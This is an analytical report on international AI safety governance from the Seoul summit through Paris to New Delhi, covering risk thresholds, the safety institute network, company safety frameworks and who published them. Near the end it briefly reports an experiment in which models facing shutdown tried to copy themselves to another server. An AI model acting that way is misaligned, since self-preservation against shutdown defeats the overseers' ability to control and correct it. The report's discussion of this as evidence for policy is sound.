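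Outsiders noticed the lack of progress. Before the Paris summit, *AI risk thresholds*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, urged the Seoul signatories to take "first steps" there towards international thresholds. Its first suggestion was that governments agree that thresholds were needed. Under the W3 plan's schedule, governments would have been comparing proposals by then.

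The ministers had hoped to have proposals for thresholds by the Paris meeting nine months later. There, the UK institute and the OECD convened a session on thresholds with people from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries. Some participants thought it would be hard to set probabilities as precise as aviation's, because frontier models are new and general-purpose and there are few past accidents to count. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The organisers wrote that the discussions had "started this urgent process" and ended their account with open questions, including what to do if a model crosses a threshold.

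There is no public record of the Seoul signatories proposing a shared threshold, before the Paris summit or since, and the statement from that summit does not mention thresholds. The immature science explains part of this, but the EU's AI Act and an American executive order had already set training-compute thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, respectively, which the signatories could have tried to reconcile. They could also have proposed a provisional threshold for help with biological weapons, since, as participants in Paris observed, developers were already setting capability thresholds for a similar group of risks. Nobody was in charge of W3, which seems at least as important as the gaps in knowledge.

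### The network of safety institutes

The annex's wording on the network is even vaguer than W3. The leaders only "articulate" their ambition for it, with no date and no list of members. But Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, immediately announced the network's creation in Seoul, as TIME reported. The US then hosted the first meeting on 20 and 21 November 2024.

The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes were not quite the same as the annex's signatories. Germany and Italy had signed the annex and were potential members, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, but the last place went to Kenya, which had not signed. The other members were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the US and the European Commission. In the network's *Mission statement* (2024), the members described themselves as technical organisations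 that aim to advance AI safety and said they were building on the annex.

The British institute and the international network then both dropped "safety" from their names. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, according to a note on UK AISI's *Our fourth progress report*. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator. MLex reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, explained the network's mission in terms of trust, and officials called public trust vital to the adoption of AI.

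The network's stated purpose is therefore less specific about danger than it was in 2024, but its work has changed less than its name. At Seoul, the leaders had already listed the exchange of evaluations as a possible form of cooperation, and the ministers had planned in paragraph 1.6, without setting a deadline, to share best practices and work together on "safety testing guidelines". In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance advises outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's best performance and keep records. This delivers a good part of the plan in paragraph 1.6, two years later and with ten of the 28 signatories. The network still had the same ten members, including the United States.

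The network has made less progress on the question behind W3. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published before the New Delhi summit, reports that the network's members agreed evaluations need clear objectives and repeatable methods. They had not settled whether evaluators should use "risk models", which are theories of how what they measure could lead to real-world harm. Without one, an evaluator can report that a model scored 80% on a biology test, but not whether that score means a severe risk.

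The American member has changed the most. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name is weak evidence of a new mission, because *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had generally replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre's independence is a greater concern. It is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. In August, the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the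 document had not been published, so the public could not see whether it contained any thresholds.

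## The Seoul company commitments: what firms promised and who published

On 21 May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each promising to set its own thresholds and publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The next day, ministers at Seoul said they planned to look for thresholds. Four more companies signed in February 2025. Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by March 2025, and the number had not risen by December.

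The companies went further than any government did that week by naming a condition under which they would stop, but they would make nearly every judgement about that condition themselves.

### The eight paragraphs

The full text in AGORA has eight numbered paragraphs. The first five cover risk management, the sixth covers internal governance, and the last two cover openness.

| Paragraph | What the companies promised | Qualifier or gap |
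|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | Before and during training only "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" | Home governments give input "as appropriate" |
| III | Explain how they will choose and apply safeguards | No standard for an adequate safeguard |
| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go ahead only if the remaining risk is below it | Processes they "intend to follow"; "only if they assess" |
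| V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this | No amount |
| VI | Assign roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources" | No test of sufficiency |
| VII | Report publicly on how they carry out paragraphs I to VI | Exceptions for added risk and for sensitive commercial information |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders help to assess risks and compliance | "If at all" |

Most of the other promises depend on the thresholds in paragraph II. The phrase "deemed intolerable" does not specify who decides. A summary of the commitments by the law firm Freshfields has "deemed by it", meaning the company. The rest of the text supports that reading, since a company sets its own threshold, judges whether a model has reached it, and decides whether the safeguards are adequate. It should consult "trusted actors" but does not have to follow their advice.

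The companies promised that they "will" set thresholds. They also accepted some limits, but these are worded only as "should". They should explain how they arrived at their thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations, and it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The strongest sentence is at the end of paragraph IV, the only numbered paragraph in which the companies use "commit" as a verb. They commit, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds. A company would rarely have to admit that it had reached this point, since it can usually hope to find a better safeguard.

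Companies used the same kind of qualifier in the documents they later published. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that most firms hedge their most important steps, including a pause in development, with wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

### A test result two weeks before launch

Suppose an invented signatory, Larkspur, plans to release a model on 15 March. The company's framework sets a threshold for biological weapons. Testers give a planning exercise to two groups of untrained people, one with the model and one with only a search engine. The model reaches the threshold if the first group scores at least 20 points higher. On 1 March the testers report that it scored 26 points higher.

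Larkspur has kept to paragraph I because it assessed the model before deployment. Running the test halfway through training would have given it months to respond, but the companies promised to test that early only "as appropriate". Under paragraph IV, Larkspur must now follow the process in its framework and may go ahead only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

A launch on 15 March is still possible. Larkspur's engineers spend ten days training the model to refuse biological questions and building a filter that blocks suspicious requests. The testers repeat the exercise and the gap falls to 8 points, so Larkspur launches on time. The safeguards may well be adequate, but the testers had only a few days to look for a way round the filter, and users will have months. The companies affirmed a commitment to external red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find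 its weaknesses. But they did not say how long safeguards must be tested or by what point outsiders must have tested them. They also did not promise to warn a government before launch. They agreed to give trusted actors, including their home governments, details that are too sensitive to publish, but again "as appropriate".

If the second test still shows a gap of 24 points, Larkspur cannot launch the model or continue developing it without breaking its promise. This requirement is the demanding part of the company commitments, and nothing in the governments' Seoul texts would have stopped the launch.

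Larkspur would still have some ways out. It could offer the model only to vetted laboratories and argue that the risk is lower there, since the commitments let companies consider the setting when they define thresholds. Its own staff could perhaps keep using the model, because the commitments do not define "deploy". It could also raise the threshold to 30 points. The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science evolves, provided they publish their reasons. Raising a threshold to meet a launch date would abuse that right, but nobody is responsible for calling it an abuse, and Larkspur could publish its reasons after the launch.

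The example also makes outside criticism easier than it is in most real cases, because Larkspur's threshold is a number. The threshold in Anthropic's May 2025 framework, as METR quotes it, was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use such weapons. With that wording, Larkspur could have argued that 26 points was not significant.

### Where the wording came from

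The two host governments described their role slightly differently. British officials wrote in the press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that the UK and South Korea had "secured" the commitments. The Korean minister, Lee Jong-ho, wrote in the same release that the companies had established them "in collaboration with" the two governments. Neither account identifies who wrote the first draft, and no draft is public.

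According to Ritchie and colleagues, the Seoul commitments drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the first of these in September 2023, after developing it with METR. OpenAI followed that December. The frameworks share the structure of an "if-then commitment", which requires certain safeguards if a model has a certain dangerous capability. Paragraphs I to IV of the Seoul commitments have the same structure, and *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) points out that a document written to satisfy them would contain the core elements of the existing frameworks.

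In the text before the numbered paragraphs, the companies also affirmed eight "current best practices", such as protecting unreleased models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and video. These closely follow the voluntary commitments that American companies made to the White House in 2023, which the British press release lists among the foundations of the new text.

By signing the Seoul text, the other companies thus agreed to do roughly what three leading developers were already doing. NCC Group, a security firm, observed on the day of the announcement in *Global AI tech companies unite in historic safety commitments for AI development* that the main outcomes matched the current practices of most frontier AI companies. The leading developers therefore had little reason to oppose the text.

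There is no public report of a company demanding that the governments remove or soften a phrase. The executives' statements in the government press release give some idea of what they liked, but the release was celebrating the agreement, so they are poor evidence of how the companies negotiated. Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops, which lets companies revise their frameworks. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, was encouraged by a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", in which he included misinformation, data security and bias. He did not mention weapons or loss of control.

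### Why companies promised more than governments

The company commitments are more demanding than the ministers' statement, probably because the companies were making promises about their own conduct. The lack of penalties cannot explain the difference, since both texts are voluntary. To make an equivalent promise, a government would have had to commit to stopping a company from releasing a model, and most governments would have needed a new law to do that. *Big AI companies sign safety pledge* (2024) reported that Donelan, the British technology secretary, believed the voluntary agreements made at Bletchley had been working and that it was too early to legislate.

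Each company could also choose its own risk thresholds, so Meta and Zhipu could sign the same sentence while meaning different things by "intolerable". The ministers had a much harder task, because they were hoping for proposals that 27 countries and the EU could consider together. This difference may help explain how Zhipu, a Chinese company, could sign on the first day of the summit when China did not join the ministerial statement on the second.

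A company that signed also gained a place on a government's list of responsible developers, with little immediate burden, and it may have hoped that a working voluntary system would make legislation less likely. But some supporters of the commitments expected them to lead to regulation or be accompanied by it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought they would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Yoshua Bengio wrote that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

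On 22 May, companies made another, less specific pledge at a forum in Seoul. The Korea Times (2024) described this pledge as aligned with the commitments of the day before. In its passage on risk, the companies promised "robust internal governance and risk management policies" and said they would consider outside test results "where appropriate" ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024). The passage contains no threshold and no condition for stopping. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments probably contain both because their drafters had three working frameworks to copy.

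The companies promised frameworks on "severe risks" without defining the term, whereas the ministers described help with chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. This left companies free to focus on other risks. According to METR, Cohere's framework mainly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These harms are real and close to the concerns Gomez had named in May 2024, but they are not the ones the ministers described.

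### Who published

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris deadline, the UK added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai to the list of signatories, as MLex (2025) reported. MiniMax and 01.ai brought the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. The table shows where the 20 companies stood in December 2025, based mainly on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks.

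| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Had a framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| Published one by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| Published a document that METR does not count | IBM, Samsung Electronics |
| Had not published a framework | 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai |

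Of the nine companies in the second row, Naver published in 2024, and G42 and Amazon published in 2025, according to the references in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that grades companies on their promises, published the earliest assessment after the deadline. It reported on 19 February that ten of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not fully met the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, summarises the Midas Project's tracker as showing that six companies complied fully, four complied partially and six fell short. These figures are consistent with METR's list, on which ten of the original sixteen have a framework.

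Almost no company published a framework after the deadline. METR counted twelve frameworks in both March and December 2025, and none of the eight companies without one in March had added one by December. Companies that already had frameworks revised them, and xAI's version in force at the end of the year was dated 20 August. The deadline appears to have prompted companies that were willing to publish, but once it had passed, the others had no further date to meet. The commitments did not make either host government responsible for following up with them.

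Zhang and colleagues also report that eight of 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had no framework, but they took the figure from METR, so it does not independently confirm METR's count. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, collected more recent evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers nine developers, seven of which had signed the commitments, and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had still not published a framework. For the other six of the eight, METR's December list remains the latest check.

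It is mostly unclear why these companies did not publish. Some may have decided that the commitments no longer applied to them, because the text covers only frontier models and a company without one has little to put in a framework. This is a weak excuse, because according to the British press release the companies would "each" publish, and METR has drafted an example framework for developers that are behind the frontier.

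A lack of concern does not explain every case either. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said in May 2024 that he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in France. Mistral promised at Seoul to publish a framework, and it may have one that the public cannot see. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers of the riskiest models supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office.

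### What counts as a framework

METR counts a document if it describes how a company will evaluate its models for severe risks and reduce those risks. It left out IBM's document, which summarizes existing governance practices, and Samsung's, which covers AI that runs on devices such as phones. Including both would raise the total from twelve to fourteen.

A stricter rule would lower the count considerably. METR's December 2025 comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. These elements are the closest to paragraphs II and IV of the commitments. Different companies lack different elements, and only six have all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Depending on the rule, between six and fourteen of the 20 signatories had done what they promised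 by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, so the lower figure may have fallen since.

Trackers also differ in how far they rely on the companies' own word. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR listed the company as not having published, and the institute reversed its own entry in 2026. A companion sheet from the same month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), gives titles and dates for five companies' frameworks but none for Z.ai. The institute sends companies a questionnaire and cites the answers for some of its entries, so the November entry may have come from Z.ai itself. Anyone checking whether a company has published a framework can avoid this problem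 by asking for its title and date.

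## The Paris statement: three versions and two refusals

Under deadlines set in Seoul, the companies' safety frameworks and the ministers' proposals on thresholds were due at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's statement does not mention thresholds, severe risks or frontier AI. Its one paragraph on safety has the same wording in the draft of 30 January, the copy sent to EU governments on 7 February and the final text, so whoever weakened it did so at least eleven days before the summit opened. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, and their reported reasons hardly overlap.

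### One paragraph in three versions

Transformer published the draft of 30 January. The other two versions are both titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The Council of the European Union's is the EU governments' copy, and the AI Action Summit's is the final version, which the French presidency released on 11 February. All three have six short paragraphs and differ very little.

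| Passage | 30 January | 7 February | 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | "XX countries" | "XX countries" | "over 100 countries" |
| Existing work on AI governance | "We take notes of efforts and discussions" | "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas" | Same as 30 January |
| Founders of a public-interest AI platform | Not named | Not named | Nine countries, in a footnote |
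| Safety | One paragraph | Identical | Identical |

The safety paragraph has three sentences. The first makes the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". In the second, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In the third, they promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue work on transparency.

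The only hazard the paragraph names is to information integrity, which mostly means protection against false or misleading content. The signatories do not say how serious the hazard is, what would trigger action or when they will act. "Will keep addressing" is fairly firm wording, but a government can satisfy it by continuing what it was already doing. The word "risks" appears nowhere else in the statement. Safety comes up once more, in a call for a "global reflection" on subjects that also include gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection. Nine months earlier, ministers at Seoul, including France's, had described models that evade human oversight or help people make biological weapons.

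The changed sentence on governance matters mainly because of when it was changed. The Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave member states until noon on 6 February, about a day, to answer yes or no. The Council recorded that they had all said yes by that evening. They were voting on a text dated 4 February. The copy of 7 February differed from that text only by "a minor update in the title", according to its cover note. The organisers therefore seem to have changed at least one sentence after the EU approved the statement, unless the EU's copy was already out of date. If they could still edit the governance paragraph that week, they could have edited the safety paragraph too.

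The deleted sentence probably referred to a working group on AI governance that brought together 29 states, international organisations, companies and civil society groups for seven months. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier explain that the group mapped the field and then reviewed existing initiatives, relying on what the organisations running them had declared. The rapporteurs did not publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify those declarations. The officials finishing the statement may have preferred not to draw attention to a mapping that the public could not read, though neither co-chair makes that connection.

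### What the earlier drafts promised

Frank Hersey, a reporter for the news service MLex, had seen an earlier draft of the closing statement than the one of 30 January by 13 December 2024. Hersey (2024) reported in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* that the organisers expected a new global forum on AI governance. The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the network of AI safety institutes would all contribute to it.

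*Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025), published after the summit, quotes a sentence from an early draft but gives no date for the draft. In that sentence, governments "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul. By 30 January, they only "note" those commitments, and the promise to monitor progress is gone. The early sentence set no date and did not specify who would do the monitoring. But it would have made governments responsible for following up with the companies, which the Seoul commitments had left to nobody.

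The final statement also omits the network of safety institutes. This may have been a side effect of dropping the proposed forum, in which the institutes would have had a role. Instead of creating a new forum, the participants reaffirm their commitment to a Global Dialogue and a scientific panel under the United Nations. The organisers could still have mentioned the network's work separately, as leaders at Seoul had done.

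The drafts weakened on other subjects as well as safety. *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (Hersey, 2025) reported on 4 February that the latest drafts had scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. They also gave the UN more prominence and the OECD less. The cuts were therefore probably not aimed at safety language alone. A host that wants dozens of signatures has a reason to cut anything a government might object to, and this host seems to have cut widely.

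It is not clear who asked for the cuts. The safety paragraph did not change after 30 January, so the feedback from EU officials that the Council recorded cannot have altered it after that date. Council of the European Union records in the Austrian parliament's database include comments on the draft that Austria sent on 31 January, but the public entry gives only the title. The American position changed during the drafting. According to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025), the Biden administration had contributed to the statement, and Donald Trump took office on 20 January. Without knowing when the monitoring sentence was removed, nobody outside the negotiations can tell which administration was in office at the time.

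### The host's agenda

France had planned a summit on other subjects well before that. Its note to EU ministers of 26 November, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024), listed the "legitimate risks and concerns" of AI as misinformation, discriminatory bias, threats to citizens' rights, malicious use, lack of transparency and a wider digital divide. Malicious use could include help with weapons, but the note does not specify this, and the list omits loss of control. Trust in AI was one of the summit's five topics, alongside public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. France suggested three main results, none of which concerned frontier models: a platform to help more countries build AI capacity, measures to make AI more environmentally sustainable, and clearer global governance.

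The note is dated three weeks after Trump's election, but working groups had been preparing results under the same five headings since June 2024, when Joe Biden was president and the Seoul statement was a few weeks old. Pressure from the Trump administration therefore cannot explain why so little of the agenda covered frontier risk, although it could explain later cuts to the text.

Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy, led the preparations. Transformer reported that she had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". She was slightly more precise in an interview shortly before the summit, saying that the debate went through something of a science fiction moment in late 2023 and that there was no evidence at present that an AI system could escape human control. This narrower claim made little difference to the summit's message.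 In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers announced "a shift from science fiction to reality". RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* reported that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

Much of the summit was about investment. Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private money for AI in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with a €200 billion plan for Europe. The public-interest projects were smaller but had named backers. France, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropies supported a $400 million foundation called Current AI (Kahn, 2025, *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*). The French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists 91 partners in a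 coalition on AI's environmental effects, including 37 technology companies and ten countries.

### The frameworks and the expert report on the sidelines

Observers had expected the Paris summit to review the companies' safety frameworks. In a preview, MLex anticipated "important updates" on the company commitments, a presentation of the International AI Safety Report and news from the network of safety institutes.

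Many of the companies had produced frameworks, but none presented its framework at the official event, according to CSIS. They used the stage to show new products instead. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended, wrote in RUSI's first commentary on the summit that organisations hastily arranged presentations of the frameworks in hotels around Paris, and that the expert report was discussed in a "back room". In RUSI's later commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet also wrote that the official programme left out any follow-up with the companies.

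This was a practical loss as well as a symbolic one. The company commitments carry no penalty, so embarrassment was the main consequence of breaking them. A session at which each signatory had to present its framework to ministers would have exposed the eight that had none. In Paris, those eight could stay silent or not attend without anyone on the main stage asking about it.

The report did get some attention at side events. At one, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, told Bengio that it was "very, very long" and that she had read 100 of the 400 pages in Chinese. Hersey took this as disparagement, but it could equally have been a mild joke from someone who had read more of the report than most politicians.

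### The American refusal

Vice President JD Vance gave the clearest account of American policy. He opened by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", which he said had been the title of the conference a couple of years earlier. He said he was there to talk about AI opportunity, and argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025) quotes his statement that the AI future "is not going to be won by handwringing about safety".

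Vance also said that large companies often call for safety rules, and that governments should ask whether such rules would mainly protect those companies from competitors. That is a fair question about some regulation, but it does not apply very well to the Paris statement, which contains no safety rules and refers to "avoiding market concentration". Tasioulas, Cofone and Green point out in *The Paris AI Summit* that the statement also expresses a hope Vance shares, that AI will benefit workers.

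The speech does not identify which sentences the US rejected. In the most specific account, from The Times as relayed by RUSI, the US had stipulated that the statement should not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* gives the same three objections, perhaps from the same report. Other accounts leave out existential risk. CSIS mentions multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a newspaper article, reports that the Americans had pushed to remove language about "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

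The final text can be checked against the three reported demands.

| Reported American demand | In the final statement |
|---|---|
| No existential risk | Not mentioned, and not in the draft of 30 January either |
| No environmental impact | Kept: AI "sustainable for people and the planet", and an observatory on AI's energy use |
| No United Nations | Kept: General Assembly resolutions, the Global Digital Compact and a UN scientific panel |

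If the US did make these demands, France refused the two that affected its own priorities. The third, on existential risk, required no concession because the subject had not been on the French agenda in November. An early draft may have contained a phrase on existential risk that France removed at American request between 20 and 30 January, but no published excerpt includes one. The reported demand is therefore weak evidence that Washington took frontier risk out of the statement, and better evidence that the US would not have signed a version with stronger safety language.

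### The British refusal

The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes the British government as saying that it "agreed with much of the leader's declaration" but felt that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Britain thus refused to sign partly because it found the text too thin, which no government had done at Bletchley or Seoul.

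This describes the statement accurately, since the text does not mention national security and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so it evidently did not share the American dislike of environmental language. Downing Street denied that it had followed Washington and said the decision was about "our own national interest".

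Observers disagreed about whether to believe this. DGA Group thought the UK saw the text as a step back from the Bletchley agreement, and Campos and Touzet, writing for RUSI, thought the refusal might show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the refusal to strategic alignment with the US and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. UKAI, a British trade body, cautiously welcomed the decision because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with.

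Each reading has some support. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary who represented Britain in Paris, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". Yet in explaining the decision, the spokesman did not mention loss of control, the lapsed promise on thresholds or the missing follow-up with companies, which were the statement's most obvious omissions from the Bletchley and Seoul work. The timing does not show which reading is right either. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK's AI safety institute, had told Transformer that the draft said "effectively nothing except for platitudes". He also thought that signing would not be in the new US administration's interest, and that if the US declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. A British official could have agreed with him about both the text and the US. The government's complaint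 about the text was sound, but it is impossible to know whether Britain would have refused to sign for that reason alone.

### How many signed

Press reports gave at least five different totals. The official list explains most of the confusion. It has 73 numbered entries, of which the first 58 are states, but Estonia appears twice, so the correct number of states is 57, as Tasioulas and colleagues report. The entry for the European Commission adds "and the 27 member states", all of which are also listed individually.

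| Total | Reported by | Probable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 57 countries | Tasioulas and colleagues | States, with Estonia counted once |
| 58 countries | The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) | States, with Estonia counted twice |
| 60 countries | BBC | The 58 numbered states plus the European Commission and the African Union Commission |
| 61 countries and regional blocs | CSIS | Entries 1 to 61, ending with the European Commission |
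| 64 signatories | HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* | Entries 1 to 64, ending with the Council of Europe |

The explanations for 60, 61 and 64 are guesses based on the numbering. Unusually for the summit declarations, the remaining entries include companies and private organisations, such as the AI firm Hugging Face and the European consumer association BEUC.

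Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had endorsed the Bletchley declaration but are missing from the Paris list. None of them gave a public explanation comparable to Britain's, and their absence does not necessarily mean they refused to sign.

### The dispute over the agenda

Tasioulas and colleagues called the statement a "welcome shift" from talk of existential threats towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and work. They were still disappointed with the summit because the leading democracies had failed to agree on an approach to regulation. People who had found Bletchley too narrow could point to improvements. Seven African states signed in Paris, compared with three at Bletchley. A government that does not expect to host a frontier developer has good reason to care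 more about access to computing power and data than about thresholds. Singh and Verdier similarly argued that public infrastructure, open standards and skills matter as much to good governance as written commitments do.

The French agenda is most convincing on access, where it produced money and institutions. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance, told Transformer that the public-interest platform was "promising" and the energy observatory an "important step forward". But the details came late. Italy voted for the statement but reserved its decision on joining the platform because, it wrote in a note to the Council, there were "not enough details about it available".

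The statement dropped frontier risk without making firmer promises about anything else, and its results on present harms were poor. For workers, the signatories recognised a need for more knowledge and a network of observatories. The statement presents human rights as a quality that AI should have and as a subject for reflection, but commits to no action on them. Groups that had campaigned on these issues for years were dissatisfied. ARTICLE 19's *AI Summit* (2025) accused the organisers of "paying lip service to human rights" while embracing deregulation, and Claire Fernandez of the digital rights organisation EDRI told Hersey that the summit had "completely ignored" AI's harms to people and the environment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which also works largely on AI's effects on society, regretted the absence of earlier summits' safety commitments, according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration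 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025).

Wider membership is not a good explanation for the omission of frontier risk either. CSIS noted that the number of participants made consensus much harder, and this surely affected the text. But 22 of the 28 countries that had endorsed Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm fifteen months earlier also signed in Paris, including China, India and Brazil. The six-paragraph statement had room for a sentence repeating that warning.

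The most important disagreement was about evidence. If Bouverot was right that nothing pointed to a loss of control, a summit on jobs, energy and access was a sensible use of leaders' time. Safety researchers replied that evidence had begun to appear. In December 2024 Apollo Research had placed several leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown, and some of them tried to copy themselves to another server, a version of the behaviour that ministers at Seoul had described. The setting was artificial and the attempts failed, so the experiment did not show that a deployed model would escape, but it makes "no evidence" too strong a claim. Bengio warned in Paris that the risks were on "a time horizon that requires world leaders to take them much more seriously".

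The researchers did not agree on a remedy. Campos and Touzet, writing for RUSI, favoured splitting future summits into two tracks, one on frontier AI and one on opportunities in the public interest, with a new forum as a fallback. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought that putting Bletchley's aims back into a broad summit would be a mistake because each group would get a diluted text, and preferred separate channels for security risks. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits.

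## The New Delhi declaration and its company commitments

Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, including the United States and the United Kingdom, which had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "frontier" or "threshold", or mention the earlier summits. AI companies made new "frontier AI commitments" at the same meeting, but these concern usage statistics and languages, and do not limit what a company may build or release.

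### Seven sections and ten uses of "voluntary"

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text, which has a section for each of the summit's seven "chakras", or pillars. In each section, governments describe what AI could do or what it requires, then refer to one or two initiatives connected with the summit.

| Section | Initiative | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | "Take note" |
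| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of successful uses | "Take note" |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks | "Recognize the development" |
| Science | Network of AI for Science Institutions | "Take note" |
| Access for social empowerment | Platform for exchanging practices | "Take note of the development" |
| Human capital | Reskilling principles and a workforce playbook | "Take note" |
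| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook | "Recognize" the first, "take note" of the second |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, which contains no deadline. Governments use their firmest verb once, in the conclusion, where they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI". Nobody could show that a government had broken this promise.

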